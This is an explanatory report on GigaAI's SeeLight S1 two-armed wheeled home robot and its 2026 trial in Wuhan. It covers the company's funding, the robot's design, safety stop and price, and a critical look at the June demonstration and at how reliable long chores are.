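# The SeeLight S1 home robot trial in Wuhan, 2026

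## GigaAI, Optics Valley and the idea of a general-purpose home robot

The SeeLight S1 (拾光, Shiguang, S1) is a household robot with two arms and a wheeled base. GigaAI, a Chinese company, launched it on 20 May 2026 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, as China's first general-purpose home robot. On 5 June a China News Service reporter watched it fetch and heat food in an apartment in Optics Valley, the everyday name for the city's East Lake High-tech Zone (武, 2026, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*). GigaAI assigned a first batch of 100 robots to housing for the zone's high-tech employees, but reports disagree on whether the robots had moved in by early June. The company also promised 100 free trial places to ordinary Wuhan families. This second trial was to begin in the third quarter of 2026 according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), but in the first half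 of 2027 according to Humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*.

### The vocabulary

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. To cook tomatoes and eggs, an embodied system has to find the pan, pick up an egg without crushing it and cope when someone has moved the salt, while a chatbot can only supply the recipe. The Chinese industry uses "humanoid" loosely for a robot with a human-like upper body and two arms, whether it walks or, like the SeeLight S1, rolls.

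A general-purpose home robot should do many jobs with the same body, such as loading the washing machine and then wiping the table, and be able to learn new ones, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which is limited to one. For the SeeLight S1, this is partly an ambition. In June its project manager, Shang Dengke, told 武 that the team was still teaching it to feed goldfish, although China Daily reported that same week that the company's promotional video showed the robot already feeding the fish.

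A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Given a view of the kitchen and a request to heat the chicken wings, it produces motor commands that bring the gripper to the microwave door, then uses each new image to produce the next commands until the door is open. A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. If the gripper pulls the handle, a good world model generates frames in which the door swings out and the plate inside comes into view, while a bad one may generate frames in which the handle stretches or the plate vanishes.

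GigaAI calls its VLA series GigaBrain and its world models GigaWorld, but the two categories overlap. The company's model page *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base* describes a system that combines understanding, prediction and action, and business reporters call GigaBrain either a VLA or a "world action model".

Prediction is useful to makers of home robots mainly because training data is scarce. Chatbots can be trained on the large amount of text on the internet, but somebody has to make recordings of robot arms opening microwaves one at a time. A world model can reduce some of that work by generating footage of situations that nobody has filmed. *GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents GigaAI's world model as a "data engine" for training VLAs. A robot trained on generated footage may pick up the world model's mistakes about how doors, cloth and liquids behave, so the method still requires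 real recordings and tests in real kitchens.

### From driving simulators to housework

Huang Guan founded GigaAI in 2023 and runs it from Beijing as chief executive. *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* (Dou) reports that he had been head of visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars. *极佳视界或赴港IPO，冲“世界模型第一股* (周, 2026) adds that he has an engineering doctorate from Tsinghua University, worked at Microsoft's and Samsung's research laboratories in China, and was a partner and vice-president for algorithms at another robotics firm, 鉴智机器人.

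GigaAI's earlier work reflects that background. The company built a driving simulator using a world model, which can generate traffic as a car's cameras would see it. Engineers can then test driving software off the road against a cyclist who swerves or a lorry that stops short. Gasgoo's *Raised 2.5 Billion Yuan in a Month* reports more than 30 carmakers and autonomous-driving companies as customers. For robots, the model has to predict the view from a robot's cameras instead of a car's, though a kitchen has many more objects that the machine is supposed to touch. GigaAI showed its own first robot, the Maker H01, on 26 November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Giga Vision Secures USD 28 Million in Series A2 Funding*, which uses another English rendering of the company's Chinese name, 极佳视界. The SeeLight S1 followed within six months.

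智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026) repeats GigaAI's claim to be the first technology company in China to work systematically on world models. The claim is hard to check because it depends so much on what "systematically" means. The company's founding date is a safer guide to how long it has worked on them.

Dou, Pandaily and Gasgoo all say GigaAI was founded in 2023, and 周 lists a first funding round in that year. Geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* wrongly describes the developer as "a Huawei-backed startup founded in 2025". The error may come from the date of Huawei's investment. In November 2025 Pandaily's *Huawei Habo Invests in Physical AI Startup “GigaAI* (2025) reported that Huawei's investment arm (usually written Hubble in English) had led a funding round jointly with another investor, Huakong Fund. Reports of the company's funding name more than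 thirty other investors, and the later rounds were far larger than the one Huawei led. Huawei is a shareholder, but none of this coverage describes it as the owner of GigaAI or a developer of the robot.

The amounts below combine the list of rounds in 周 with the two reports from Pandaily. Dates are those of the announcements.

| Date | Round | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Seed | In the order of 10 million yuan |
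| September 2024 | Angel and angel+ | Nearly 50 million yuan |
| February 2025 | Angel++ | Tens of millions of yuan |
| August 2025 | Pre-A and Pre-A+ | Several hundred million yuan |
| November 2025 | A1 | In the order of 100 million yuan |
| Late 2025 | A2 | US$28 million |
| March 2026 | Pre-B | Nearly 1 billion yuan |
| April 2026 | B1 | Nearly 1.5 billion yuan |
| June 2026 | B2 | 1 billion yuan |

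The last three funding rounds raised about 3.5 billion yuan (US$518 million), roughly seven times the total from all the company's A-stage rounds. According to Dou, they lifted GigaAI's valuation above 10 billion yuan. GigaAI said it would spend the June money on data, algorithms, its foundation model and putting more robots into homes and factories.

GigaAI's factory business is larger than its home business for now. Dou counted about 100 orders for the SeeLight S1 in mid-June. That same month, GigaAI signed an agreement with Longsheng Technology, a car-parts manufacturer in Wuxi, to deploy 1,000 Maker robots over three years. It had already arranged for the Maker H01 to unload boxes and carry goods for a subsidiary of the carmaker FAW. A robot that repeats a few tasks in a factory faces far less variety than one in a family kitchen, so these contracts are weak evidence of how well GigaAI's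 robots would work in homes. However, they mean the company's income need not depend on the home robot working soon.

In July The Standard's *Embodied AI startup GigaAI plans Hong Kong IPO at US3b valuation*, drawing on Huang's interview with Bloomberg, reported that the company might list in Hong Kong that year and was seeking a valuation of US$3 billion in its next funding round. GigaAI replied that the listing report misread its founder's words, according to 东方财富网's *极佳视界回应IPO传闻* (2026). Eight weeks later, on 16 September, 可 (2026) reported in *极佳视界完成股改并计划冲刺港股IPO* that GigaAI had converted itself into a joint-stock company and intended to apply to the Hong Kong exchange. The home trial therefore took place while the company was raising large sums and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong interest in favourable publicity.

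### The Wuhan company and the people behind the robot

China Daily attributes the robot to a Wuhan firm, Hubei Giga World Robot Co, and never mentions GigaAI, while the business press attributes it to GigaAI in Beijing. These are the same enterprise. China Daily names Zhu Zheng as the Wuhan company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Ye Yun as its partner and vice-president for research and development. GigaAI's GigaWorld-0 paper lists both as authors, along with Huang Guan. Hubei Giga World Robot Co is best understood as GigaAI's company in Hubei, though it is less clear whether GigaAI owns all of it or shares it with local investors.

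SeeLight is a brand within GigaAI, and Zhu is its chief executive as well as GigaAI's chief scientist. The fullest account of it comes from a promotional text in the company's voice, 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026). The text announces an agreement with Red Star Macalline, a chain of furniture malls, to try out robots as showroom greeters and guides and to explore opening SeeLight shops in the malls. It also names a third senior figure, Sun Shaoyan, co-founder and vice-president for products. The brand's Chinese name, 拾光, is a pun that sounds like 时光, the ordinary word for time, but its first character means "to pick up". The text explains the name as a wish that families might pick up the time that housework takes. GigaAI expects experience from the malls to improve its world models, and the text says such places offer advantages in data security. That is reasonable,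 since a furnished showroom has sofas and kitchens but no family whose private life the cameras might record, though it also lacks a family's mess.

The two researchers, Zhu and Ye, are both executives describing their own product. Zhu speaks more than Ye about purposes, and told 武 that AI should solve people's problems in the real world and not stay on a screen. Ye gave China Daily most of its technical description, including the claim that the robot works from an understanding of its surroundings and needs no preset route or script.

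### Public money and public targets

Local government had a stake in GigaAI before the robot's launch in Wuhan in May 2026. Gasgoo's *Gigaai aims to become the "OpenAI of the physical world"* lists Optics Valley Industrial Investment and Changjiang Capital among the investors in the March round and describes both as state-backed. Wuhan High-tech invested in April.

These investments fit into a wider provincial effort. Hubei has adopted an implementation plan for its humanoid industry and set up a 10 billion yuan fund of funds, according to 武, who cites the Hubei Humanoid Robot Industry Alliance, the province's trade body for the field. The fund invests in other funds, which then choose companies, so robot makers do not receive the money directly. The plan also aims for local suppliers to provide 85% of core components. Optics Valley has more than 30 companies from along the supply chain,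 according to the same report.

Other counts of the industry are much higher, depending on what they include. *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz* (2026), on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Academic Divisions (CASAD), quotes Yuan Chao, the head of the robot maker HandX, as saying the province had 20 core component companies and nearly 1,000 "related enterprises". According to Yuan, Hubei firms already supplied more than 80% of the hardware in HandX's hospital robot. If that is right, the 85% target is within reach for at least some machines, although a share of all hardware is not the same as a share of core components. A robot with a local shell, frame and wiring can still depend on motors or chips from elsewhere.

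The most visible public institution is the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which the provincial party committee and government created. It opened in Optics Valley on 4 June 2025 and formed a company that September to run it commercially. 人民日报海外版's *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026) describes a training floor of 3,100 square metres with full-size copies of shops, factories and homes, where more than a hundred robots practise at once. In the mock supermarket, a trainer stands behind a humanoid and uses a hand controller to steer its arm towards a packet of crisps. Wrist cameras record images while the system logs each joint's movement. Other trainers wear headsets and perform the task themselves so that the software can capture human motion. Annotators then discard the bad recordings and label the rest. GigaAI's world models are supposed to shorten this slow, manual process of producing training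 data.

人民日报海外版 puts the center's output at 24,000 usable data entries a day. Four months earlier, the center's chief operating officer had told CASAD that it produced just over a million a year, a total it would pass in six weeks at the newer rate. Either production grew several times over or the two figures count different things, and neither measures how much a robot learns from an entry. Fifteen companies had moved into the center by June 2026. Its head of operations, Huang Quanzhou, knows the field well, but his job is to promote the province's robots. He has commented prominently on the SeeLight trial, telling China Daily that it marked a transition from laboratories and factories to real households.

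China's national government has been interested in embodied AI since at least 2025, when it entered the government's annual work report. On 9 June 2026, four days after the Wuhan demonstration, the industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies set a goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reports that their directive obliges local governments and state-owned enterprises to test embodied AI in manufacturing, logistics, retail and healthcare. The list does not include private homes. The first 100 SeeLight robots would make up one per cent of the goal if all of them counted towards it.

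## The SeeLight S1: body, safety features and price

The SeeLight S1 is 1.67 metres tall, with a rounded body, a wheeled base and two arms that end in grippers instead of fingered hands. 武, who watched the robot at work in June 2026, found that it moved smoothly and made almost no noise. It takes up less than one square metre of floor. It runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge, so it could work for about 19 hours a day if it stopped only to recharge. 武 does not say what work the eight-hour figure assumes, and constant lifting would presumably shorten the running time.

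GigaAI has published little else about the body. When the technology magazine Stuff looked for specifications, the company's website listed only the Maker H01, and didn't give the strength or weight even of that robot. A heavier robot does more harm if it bumps into somebody, and strength affects whether a robot that can fetch a bowl can also lift a full pot of soup.

### Wheels and grippers

Wheels largely remove the problem of balance. A two-legged machine has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, and it may fall over if its motors cut out. A robot on a broad base can stand still without using its motors, which saves battery power. Humanoid.guide says the wheels may simplify balance, but that the robot still has to coordinate its arms, make sense of a cluttered room and behave safely around people.

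Because it moves on wheels, the S1 cannot climb stairs. This hardly matters inside a single-level flat, but the robot could not serve both floors of a two-storey home or take the rubbish down from a building without a lift. Thresholds are a more common obstacle. Chinese flats often have a raised sill at the bathroom or balcony door to hold back water, and a wheel can roll over it only if it is low compared with the wheel. GigaAI's promotional video shows the S1 cleaning a toilet and hanging out laundry, so it could presumably reach those places in the home where the company filmed. The maximum step height it can cross is unknown.

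It is also unclear which doorways the robot fits through, since a base that takes up "less than one square metre" could be 95 centimetres square, too wide for an 80-centimetre doorway. Guo Renjie, founder of the robot maker Zeroth, argues that household robots need their own size specifications and small joint modules to keep their weight down, according to tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots*. A full-height machine like the S1 can reach a worktop easily, but it takes up more space in a narrow kitchen than a smaller robot would.

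Grippers are a similar compromise. A simple gripper opens and closes, so the software only has to choose its position, angle and grip force. A five-fingered hand can have about twenty joints, each of which adds cost and can break. A gripper is good enough for a plate, a cupboard handle or a shirt sleeve, but it is poor at tasks that people do by moving an object within one hand, such as fastening a small button or picking one pill out of several. Two arms can make up for some of this, since one gripper can hold a jar while the other turns the lid. China Daily found a couple, both aged 75, who had written to GigaAI about the trial and hoped a robot would remind them to take their medicine. A loudspeaker is enough for the reminder, but pushing a tablet out of its foil would be hard for a gripper.

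### Mapping a new home

When the S1 first enters a home, it scans the rooms, maps them in three dimensions and locates the furniture. 武 does not name the sensors or the method. Robots usually do this by simultaneous localization and mapping, which means working out the map and their own position on it together. Such a robot measures the distance to the surfaces around it, rolls forward a little and measures again. It uses the turning of its wheels to estimate how far it has moved, then lines up the two sets of measurements. Small errors build up because wheels slip, and the software corrects them when the robot returns to a corner it has already measured.

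A robot vacuum cleaner can manage with a flat floor plan that marks walls and table legs, but a robot with arms needs a map that also shows the height of the tabletop and any shelf above it. Otherwise, it may hit the shelf with its elbow while reaching for a cup.

If the family later moves the furniture, someone tells the robot to "relearn the environment" (重新学习环境), and it updates its map within a few minutes, without a visit from an engineer. Ye Yun, the Wuhan company's research chief, described a more capable robot to China Daily, saying it notices rearranged furniture in real time and adjusts. The command would be unnecessary if the S1 could adjust to every change this way, but the two accounts are compatible if it uses a stored map to get from room to room and live camera images to handle what is in front of it. It could then adjust to a chair pushed half a metre to the left without a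 command, but would need one if a fridge were moved to another wall.

The spoken update also depends on somebody noticing that the map is out of date. That is easy when a new sofa arrives, but harder when children build things out of boxes and leave them in the hall. GigaAI wants homes with children, pets or elderly people for its family trial.

### The safety stop

GigaAI says that the S1 has a "compliant control mechanism" to protect the people and animals around it, but reports differ on what triggers it. According to Gizmochina (2026), the robot stops immediately if it accidentally touches a person or a pet while moving. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* also describes a stop on contact. tech360.tv says the robot freezes "upon encountering" pets or children, which could mean that it stops before touching them. Both eWeek and tech360.tv relied on the South China Morning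 Post's coverage, so the difference may come from rewording the same statement. Stopping on contact is the better-supported reading, and it fits the term "compliant control."

Compliant control makes a robot's arm behave like a spring. A conventional factory arm drives towards its target position, and its motors push harder if something is in the way. In the simplest version of compliant control, the arm pushes with a force

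F = k × d

where d is the distance between where the gripper is and where it should be, and k is the stiffness that the engineers have chosen. Suppose a child's hand blocks the gripper two centimetres short of its target. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre the arm presses with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram sack of rice. With a stiffness of 200 it presses with 4 newtons, about the weight of a large potato. (These are illustrative figures, since GigaAI has given none for the S1.) The software can also compare the force it measures with the force it expects, and halt the robot when the gap grows too large.

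The force limit that stops the arm is hard to set because housework consists largely of touching things. A low limit would make the robot stop whenever a towel snags on a drawer, while a high one would let the arm press harder on a person before stopping. Stopping on contact also does not prevent the first knock, whose force depends on the robot's speed and its unpublished weight. Sensors in the arm might not detect a cat's tail under a wheel.

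Freezing is not always the safest response. A robot that stops while holding a pan of hot oil leaves the oil within a child's reach, and a gripper that freezes around a finger keeps hold of it unless the joints give way when somebody pulls. The S1's wheeled base helps, because it makes the robot much less likely than one on legs to topple when it stops mid-movement.

GigaAI does not appear to have published any test of the mechanism, and none of the reports that describe it cites one. A useful test would measure how hard the arm presses before it stops, how far the base keeps rolling and how often the robot misses a light touch. The company says the robot has this safety stop, but without such measurements nobody outside the company can tell how well it works.

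### Is it a Maker H01?

Stuff called the Maker H01 "extremely similar-looking" to the S1, so GigaAI may be selling one machine under two names. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The company unveiled the two robots within six months of each other, which is a short time to design a second body. Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries* reports that GigaAI meant the H01 for homes as well as factories and shops, and shipped the first one to the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which later helped to unveil the S1.

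GigaAI, however, presents the two robots as separate product lines. 智东西 lists the Shiguang series for homes and the Maker series for industry, and does not mention common parts. No source establishes that the two robots share hardware. They may well have the same arms or base under different shells, but their resemblance in photographs is not enough to confirm it.

If the S1's body matches the H01's, GigaAI's published experiments, which used the H01, are a better guide to the S1. Shared parts would also make the S1 cheaper to build, because the 1,000 Maker robots that GigaAI has agreed to deploy with Longsheng Technology would increase the volume of its orders.

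### What it costs

Zhu Zheng told Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper, that the company hoped to bring the S1's hardware cost below 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) by June 2027. According to eWeek, that would cut the current price roughly in half, which implies that a robot now costs about 200,000 yuan. At that price, the hardware for 100 free family places would cost about 20 million yuan, less than one per cent of what GigaAI raised between March and June 2026. The company can easily afford to lend robots to families, though selling them to families is much harder.

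The target is for hardware cost, while a shop price also has to cover software, delivery, repairs and profit. Some articles present the target as a shop price. Humanoid.guide, retelling a Fast Company article, reports that the robot will reach stores in June 2027 at about $15,000, which would leave GigaAI almost nothing above the cost of the machine.

GigaAI also told China Daily that members of the public it surveyed found a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable. The newspaper does not report the sample size or who was surveyed. If the finding is accurate, the 2027 target of cutting the hardware cost by about half looks too modest. If GigaAI sold the robot for 75,000 yuan, the middle of that range, and kept a fifth of that for everything besides hardware, the hardware could cost no more than 60,000 yuan, which is 70% below the implied present cost.

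Shang Dengke, the project manager, told Wu that the robots were still too expensive for ordinary families and that the team was counting on mass production and Chinese-made core components to lower the cost. He thought robots that can do housework could enter ordinary homes, as cars have, within three to five years. Residents whom Wu interviewed at random mostly wanted to know whether such a robot would be useful and worth the money.

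Cheaper robots are already on sale, but they do far less. On 20 September 2026 Qiyuan, a consumer brand linked to the robot maker AgiBot, began selling two personal robots, the Q1 and the T1, from 19,999 yuan, a fifth of GigaAI's hardware target. 爱范儿's *19999 元起，启元机器人想把个人机器人先卖进普通人的生活* (2026) reports that the T1 Pro, at 29,999 yuan, can avoid obstacles, come when called, carry things while following its owner and return to its charger. Qiyuan is marketing the robots for fun and programming first, and for practical use later. 爱范儿 considers this the more sensible approach, because buyers who expect a robot to cook and do the laundry are likely to be badly disappointed. GigaAI has taken the opposite approach with the S1, which will have to do housework well enough to justify a much higher price.

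### The planned successor, the S2

GigaAI announced a successor less than three weeks after launching the S1. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that the SeeLight S2 was due in the third quarter of 2026, with a smaller chassis, longer battery life, arms that cover a wider area and better algorithms. 武 gives figures for what seem to be the same changes but does not use the name S2. Some of these figures are ambiguous, so the results below depend on how one reads them.

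| Feature | Planned change | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Battery life | Up 70% | 13.6 hours instead of 8 |
| Volume of the base | Down 60% | About 26% shorter in every direction, or 37% narrower if the height stays the same |
| Working range of the arms | Up 40% | 40% more reach if "range" means distance, but only about 12% if it means volume |
| Working height | Up to 2.2 metres | 53 centimetres above the top of the S1's head |

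The battery would last through most of a household's waking day. But if the longer battery life came entirely from a bigger battery and the charger stayed the same, a full charge would take 3.4 hours instead of two.

The smaller base may matter most in practice. A base 70 centimetres wide, for instance, would shrink to about 52 centimetres under the first interpretation in the table and 44 under the second. The team wants a smaller base so that the robot can handle narrow passages and small flats, which suggests that the S1 has trouble with them. 武 saw it in a flat of 150 square metres, where it had plenty of room to turn. The extra height is for fetching things from high shelves and cleaning windows.

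These improvements also conflict with one another. A robot tips over when its centre of gravity moves beyond the edge of its base. Longer arms hold a load further out, which shifts the centre of gravity towards that edge, and a narrower base brings the edge closer. A heavy battery low in the body would make the robot more stable, but it has to fit into 40% of the old space.

Whether the S2 launched on time is unconfirmed. In mid-June 智东西 reported that GigaAI would open pre-orders for a "founder's edition" for real homes when it launched the S2. On 25 August the promotional text from 今日热点网 still mentioned only the S1. The launch quarter ended on 30 September, and by early December no report of a launch had been found.

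## The June 2026 demonstration in a Wuhan apartment

On 5 June 2026, sixteen days after the launch, Wu visited a 150-square-metre flat in Optics Valley and asked an S1 to fetch bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave. The food reached the dining table in less than eight minutes.

Two days later in Global Times, Shen and Du described two S1 robots working at the same time, crediting the account to China News Service, the agency 武 works for. One robot made the breakfast, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher, while the other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. 武's article, as Science and Technology Daily reprinted it, mentions one robot and only the food. The agency may have published a longer version, and some details may have come from Zhu Zheng, the head of the SeeLight brand, who spoke to Global Times that day and supplied its photograph.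 The evidence for the breakfast is better than the evidence for the laundry, because a named reporter gave the order and saw the food arrive, while the account of the laundry is second-hand.

The two articles also word the order differently. Global Times quotes it as "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", which would leave the robot to decide what to make. 武's order named both foods, the sequence and the appliance, so the robot had much less to work out. 武's wording is more likely to be right because 武 gave the order in person.

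Global Times calls the place a "model apartment", and eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) calls it a "demonstration apartment". 武 calls it only an apartment. A model apartment can have an ordinary microwave and wardrobe, but it has no residents to leave a schoolbag in front of the dishwasher or put the bread in a different cupboard, and the company decides what is in the fridge.

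Eight minutes is slow but tolerable for a hot breakfast. If the microwave ran for two of them, the robot spent about six minutes moving and handling things, perhaps twice as long as a person would. Neither article gives a time for the laundry, but other home robots have reportedly needed more than ten minutes to fold one garment. A single S1 would also have to finish making breakfast before it could do the laundry.

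### What it did, what the video shows and what it is still learning

GigaAI's promotional video shows far more housework than the demonstration did. According to China Daily, the video shows the S1 working through a whole day, making the bed, cooking tomatoes and eggs, and pouring milk. After the family leaves for work, it does the washing and cleans the toilet, then wipes its grippers with wet wipes. An earlier eWeek article says company footage also showed the robot chopping vegetables and opening curtains.

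The table sorts the chores by the best evidence for each.

| Chore | Best evidence | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching bread and serving it | Reported from the apartment | None |
| Heating chicken in a microwave | Reported from the apartment | The video has bread in the microwave instead |
| Clearing the table, loading the dishwasher | Reported from the apartment | Second-hand account |
| Emptying the dryer, folding clothes, putting them away | Reported from the apartment | Second-hand account; the video also shows folding |
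| Chopping vegetables, frying eggs, cooking tomatoes and eggs | Company video only | None |
| Pouring milk | Company video only | None |
| Making the bed, opening curtains | Company video only | None |
| Loading the washing machine | Company video only | None |
| Hanging out laundry | Company video | A press photograph shows it at the launch on 20 May |
| Tidying the bathroom, cleaning the toilet | Company video only | None |
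| Straightening the sofa and tea table, watering plants | Company video only | None |
| Feeding goldfish | Still being taught | The video shows the robot feeding fish |
| Arranging flowers | Still being taught | None |
| Tidying toys | Still being taught | None |

*Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a reprint of the China Daily article, includes the laundry photograph, with a caption saying that the S1 is hanging out clothes at its debut in Wuhan. This is some evidence that the robot did the task in public and not only on film, but a still picture cannot show whether it hung up a whole load or whether somebody handed it the shirt.

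The accounts of the goldfish feeding conflict less than they appear to, because the robot had to feed the fish properly only once for the video, while the project manager, Shang Dengke, presumably keeps teaching a skill until the robot can repeat it reliably. The robot may also be unable to repeat other chores in the video reliably, since China Daily does not report how many takes GigaAI needed or whether the video runs at normal speed.

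Geekspin blurs this distinction by saying the robot demonstrated the video's morning routine "in a real apartment". GigaAI may well have filmed in one, but none of these articles describes a journalist watching the S1 fry an egg, which is much harder than heating chicken wings. A microwave shuts off on a timer, so it doesn't matter if the robot comes back a minute late, but an egg in hot oil keeps cooking while the robot plans its next action.

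Shang also listed skills for later, including reading picture books aloud, keeping people company and cleaning up after pets. The same month, the overseas edition of People's Daily published photographs of humanoids at the Hubei innovation center learning to tidy a living room and arrange flowers, tasks similar to those Shang's team was teaching. The captions do not identify the humanoids as SeeLight robots.

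### Seven chores and a thousand runs per step

According to 武, the S1 can complete seven "subtasks" (子任务) on its own. The article names four: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning the tabletop. These are whole chores, whereas "subtask" in robotics more often means one stage of a chore, such as opening the microwave door, which 武 calls a step. "Washing dishes" probably means loading the dishwasher, as in the Global Times account, rather than washing by hand, which is a different skill and hard for a gripper.

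Heating food takes more than ten steps, among them grasping, opening and closing doors, and timing. 武 does not list them all, but if the chicken wings start in a fridge, the robot might have to do the following:

1. Roll to the fridge.
2. Open it.
3. Pick up the dish.
4. Close the fridge.
5. Roll to the microwave.
6. Open its door.
7. Put the dish inside.
8. Close the door.
9. Set the timer.
10. Open the door when the time is up.
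11. Take out the hot dish.
12. Carry it to the table.

Each step was trained a thousand times or more ("上千次"). People's Daily Online's Japanese edition gave the figure as "several thousand" when it retold the report, but the lower figure is safer because the Chinese report is the original.

Even at a thousand practice runs per step, the ten steps of heating food would require 10,000 runs, and all seven chores would require 70,000 if the other six are about as long. If each run takes 30 seconds, including the time to put the dish back for the next one, one robot would need 583 hours to complete them all, or 24 days without a break. At three thousand runs per step, it would need 73 days.

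Global Times also reports that the robots learned the chores in less than a month of on-site training. eWeek attributes this claim to the company, which must be the source, since a visiting reporter could not have watched a month of practice. Two robots could complete 70,000 half-minute runs in a month, but 210,000 would take them more than five weeks of nonstop work. More likely, the robots could already grasp a dish and pull a door when they arrived, and spent the month adjusting to the flat. Chores also share steps, so practice at opening a microwave may have helped with the dishwasher.

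武 does not define "training run", which could mean an attempt by the robot itself, a simulated attempt, or a recording of a human trainer like those the Hubei innovation center collects. 朱 (2025), reporting for Hubei Daily, saw trainers there repeatedly perform the motions of folding a quilt or filling a fridge. GigaAI may have trained the S1 similarly, but 朱's article covers the center's general work, not this robot.

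A newer approach would need far less practice. NVIDIA describes a model from the American company Skild AI, also called S1, that is designed to carry out a long, unfamiliar task after seeing one video of it, with no further training. Mossalgue, in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, finds that the company's tests suggest robots may need less data for each task, but that reliable completion remains uncertain. Much of GigaAI's thousand runs may go into making the robot succeed nearly every time, rather than getting it to attempt the chore at all.

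### What the training implies about an unfamiliar home

"On-site" most naturally means in the flat itself. If so, 武 watched the S1 in its most familiar home, with a microwave door it had already opened many times. The demonstration is then fair evidence that the robot can learn a set of chores in one home, but very weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar one.

How much this matters depends on what the month was for. If the S1 needs a month of practice in every new home, the 100 free family places would require up to 100 robot-months of training, probably with engineers present in the homes. If its skills carry over, it needs only the few minutes of mapping that GigaAI describes. It could easily be that most chores work on the first day and a few need help.

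A map shows the robot where the microwave is, but not that this one opens with a push button when the last one had a handle. In *世界机器人大会现场，TA们“上得厅堂下得厨房* (戴 and 张, 2026), an employee of the robot maker X Square (自变量) says that every home has its own layout, furniture and lighting, and that the steps in chores vary too much for anyone to write all the rules in advance.

Zhu, a GigaAI executive, told Global Times that a dancing robot mostly needs control of its movements, which engineers can train in simulation, while a household robot needs "far stronger generalization across scenarios and tasks". Ye Yun, another GigaAI executive, told China Daily that the S1 can adapt to different home layouts. Neither gave an example of the S1 doing a chore in a home where it had not trained.

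GigaAI could easily test whether the robot works in other homes by taking it to a neighbour's flat, giving it the same order ten times and counting how often it makes breakfast successfully. X Square already sends its robots to customers' homes. One of its engineers told AFP that working in a "completely unfamiliar environment" was very challenging, but that the unfamiliar data helped the robot improve (*AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*, 2026).

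### Why long chores fail

A robot can be good at every step of a chore and still be bad at the chore. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and the robot gets only one try at each, it completes all n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

Take the twelve steps for the chicken wings. At 99% per step the robot serves the food 89% of the time (0.99¹²). At 95%, which sounds nearly as good, it succeeds only 54% of the time. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements of the S1.)

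A failure is more likely when a family uses the robot all day. Five chores of this length take 60 steps, so at 99% reliability per step, all five would go right on only 55% of days.

To finish a twelve-step chore 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.92% of the time, or fail roughly once in 1,200 attempts. A thousand practice runs of a step would hardly be enough to confirm that rate, because a robot that good would fail less than once in them on average. This is one reason a convincing video can come years before a product. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American compared home robots with the driverless taxi company Waymo. Its cars were on the road in 2009, but the roboticist could not buy a ride until 2024.

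Retries make the chore much more likely to succeed. If the robot notices that the dish has slipped from its gripper and reaches for it again, with the same chance of success as before, the step fails only if both tries fail. At 95% per try, that happens once in 400 steps (0.05 × 0.05), so each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chore 97% of the time.

That is optimistic, because a second try often fails for the same reason as the first. If glare from the window hides the edge of the dish, the edge will still be hidden ten seconds later. The middle column below is therefore based on the assumption that the robot corrects only half of its failures.

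| Success per try | Chore succeeds, no retries | Half of failures put right | One retry with the same odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 54% | 74% | 97% |
| 90% | 28% | 54% | 89% |

The robot can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. It can pick up a dropped bread roll, but it can't repair a broken egg. The steps also affect one another, so the formula is only a rough guide. For example, a dish that goes into the microwave crooked is harder to take out.

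Ye told China Daily that the S1 keeps working when people deliberately disrupt it. That may be true, but neither 武 nor Global Times describes anyone in the Wuhan flat moving the chicken wings to test it. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, by contrast, 戴 and 张 watched Galbot (银河通用) staff shift the bread, take away the kettle and move the cups while a robot was making breakfast. The robot stopped, found its target again, changed its path and carried on.

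### Attempts, failures and remote control

Neither Wu nor Global Times says how many times the S1 had tried the task that day, whether it dropped anything or whether it got stuck on any of the other chores. With one reported success and no count of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. A robot that finished the chore only 54% of the time would still succeed in front of a single visitor more often than not, and if its staff could restart it twice, it would have about a 90% chance of at least one complete run. GigaAI has published success rates from laboratory tests, but none for this apartment.

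The two articles also don't say whether staff could take over remotely. In remote operation, a person watches through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with a headset or hand controllers. To someone in the kitchen, this can look exactly like a robot working alone. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened in Wuhan, and 武 writes that the robot does its seven chores independently. Zhu's assurance that the S1 "is not completing pre-written scripts" doesn't rule out remote operation, because a remotely controlled robot doesn't follow a script either.

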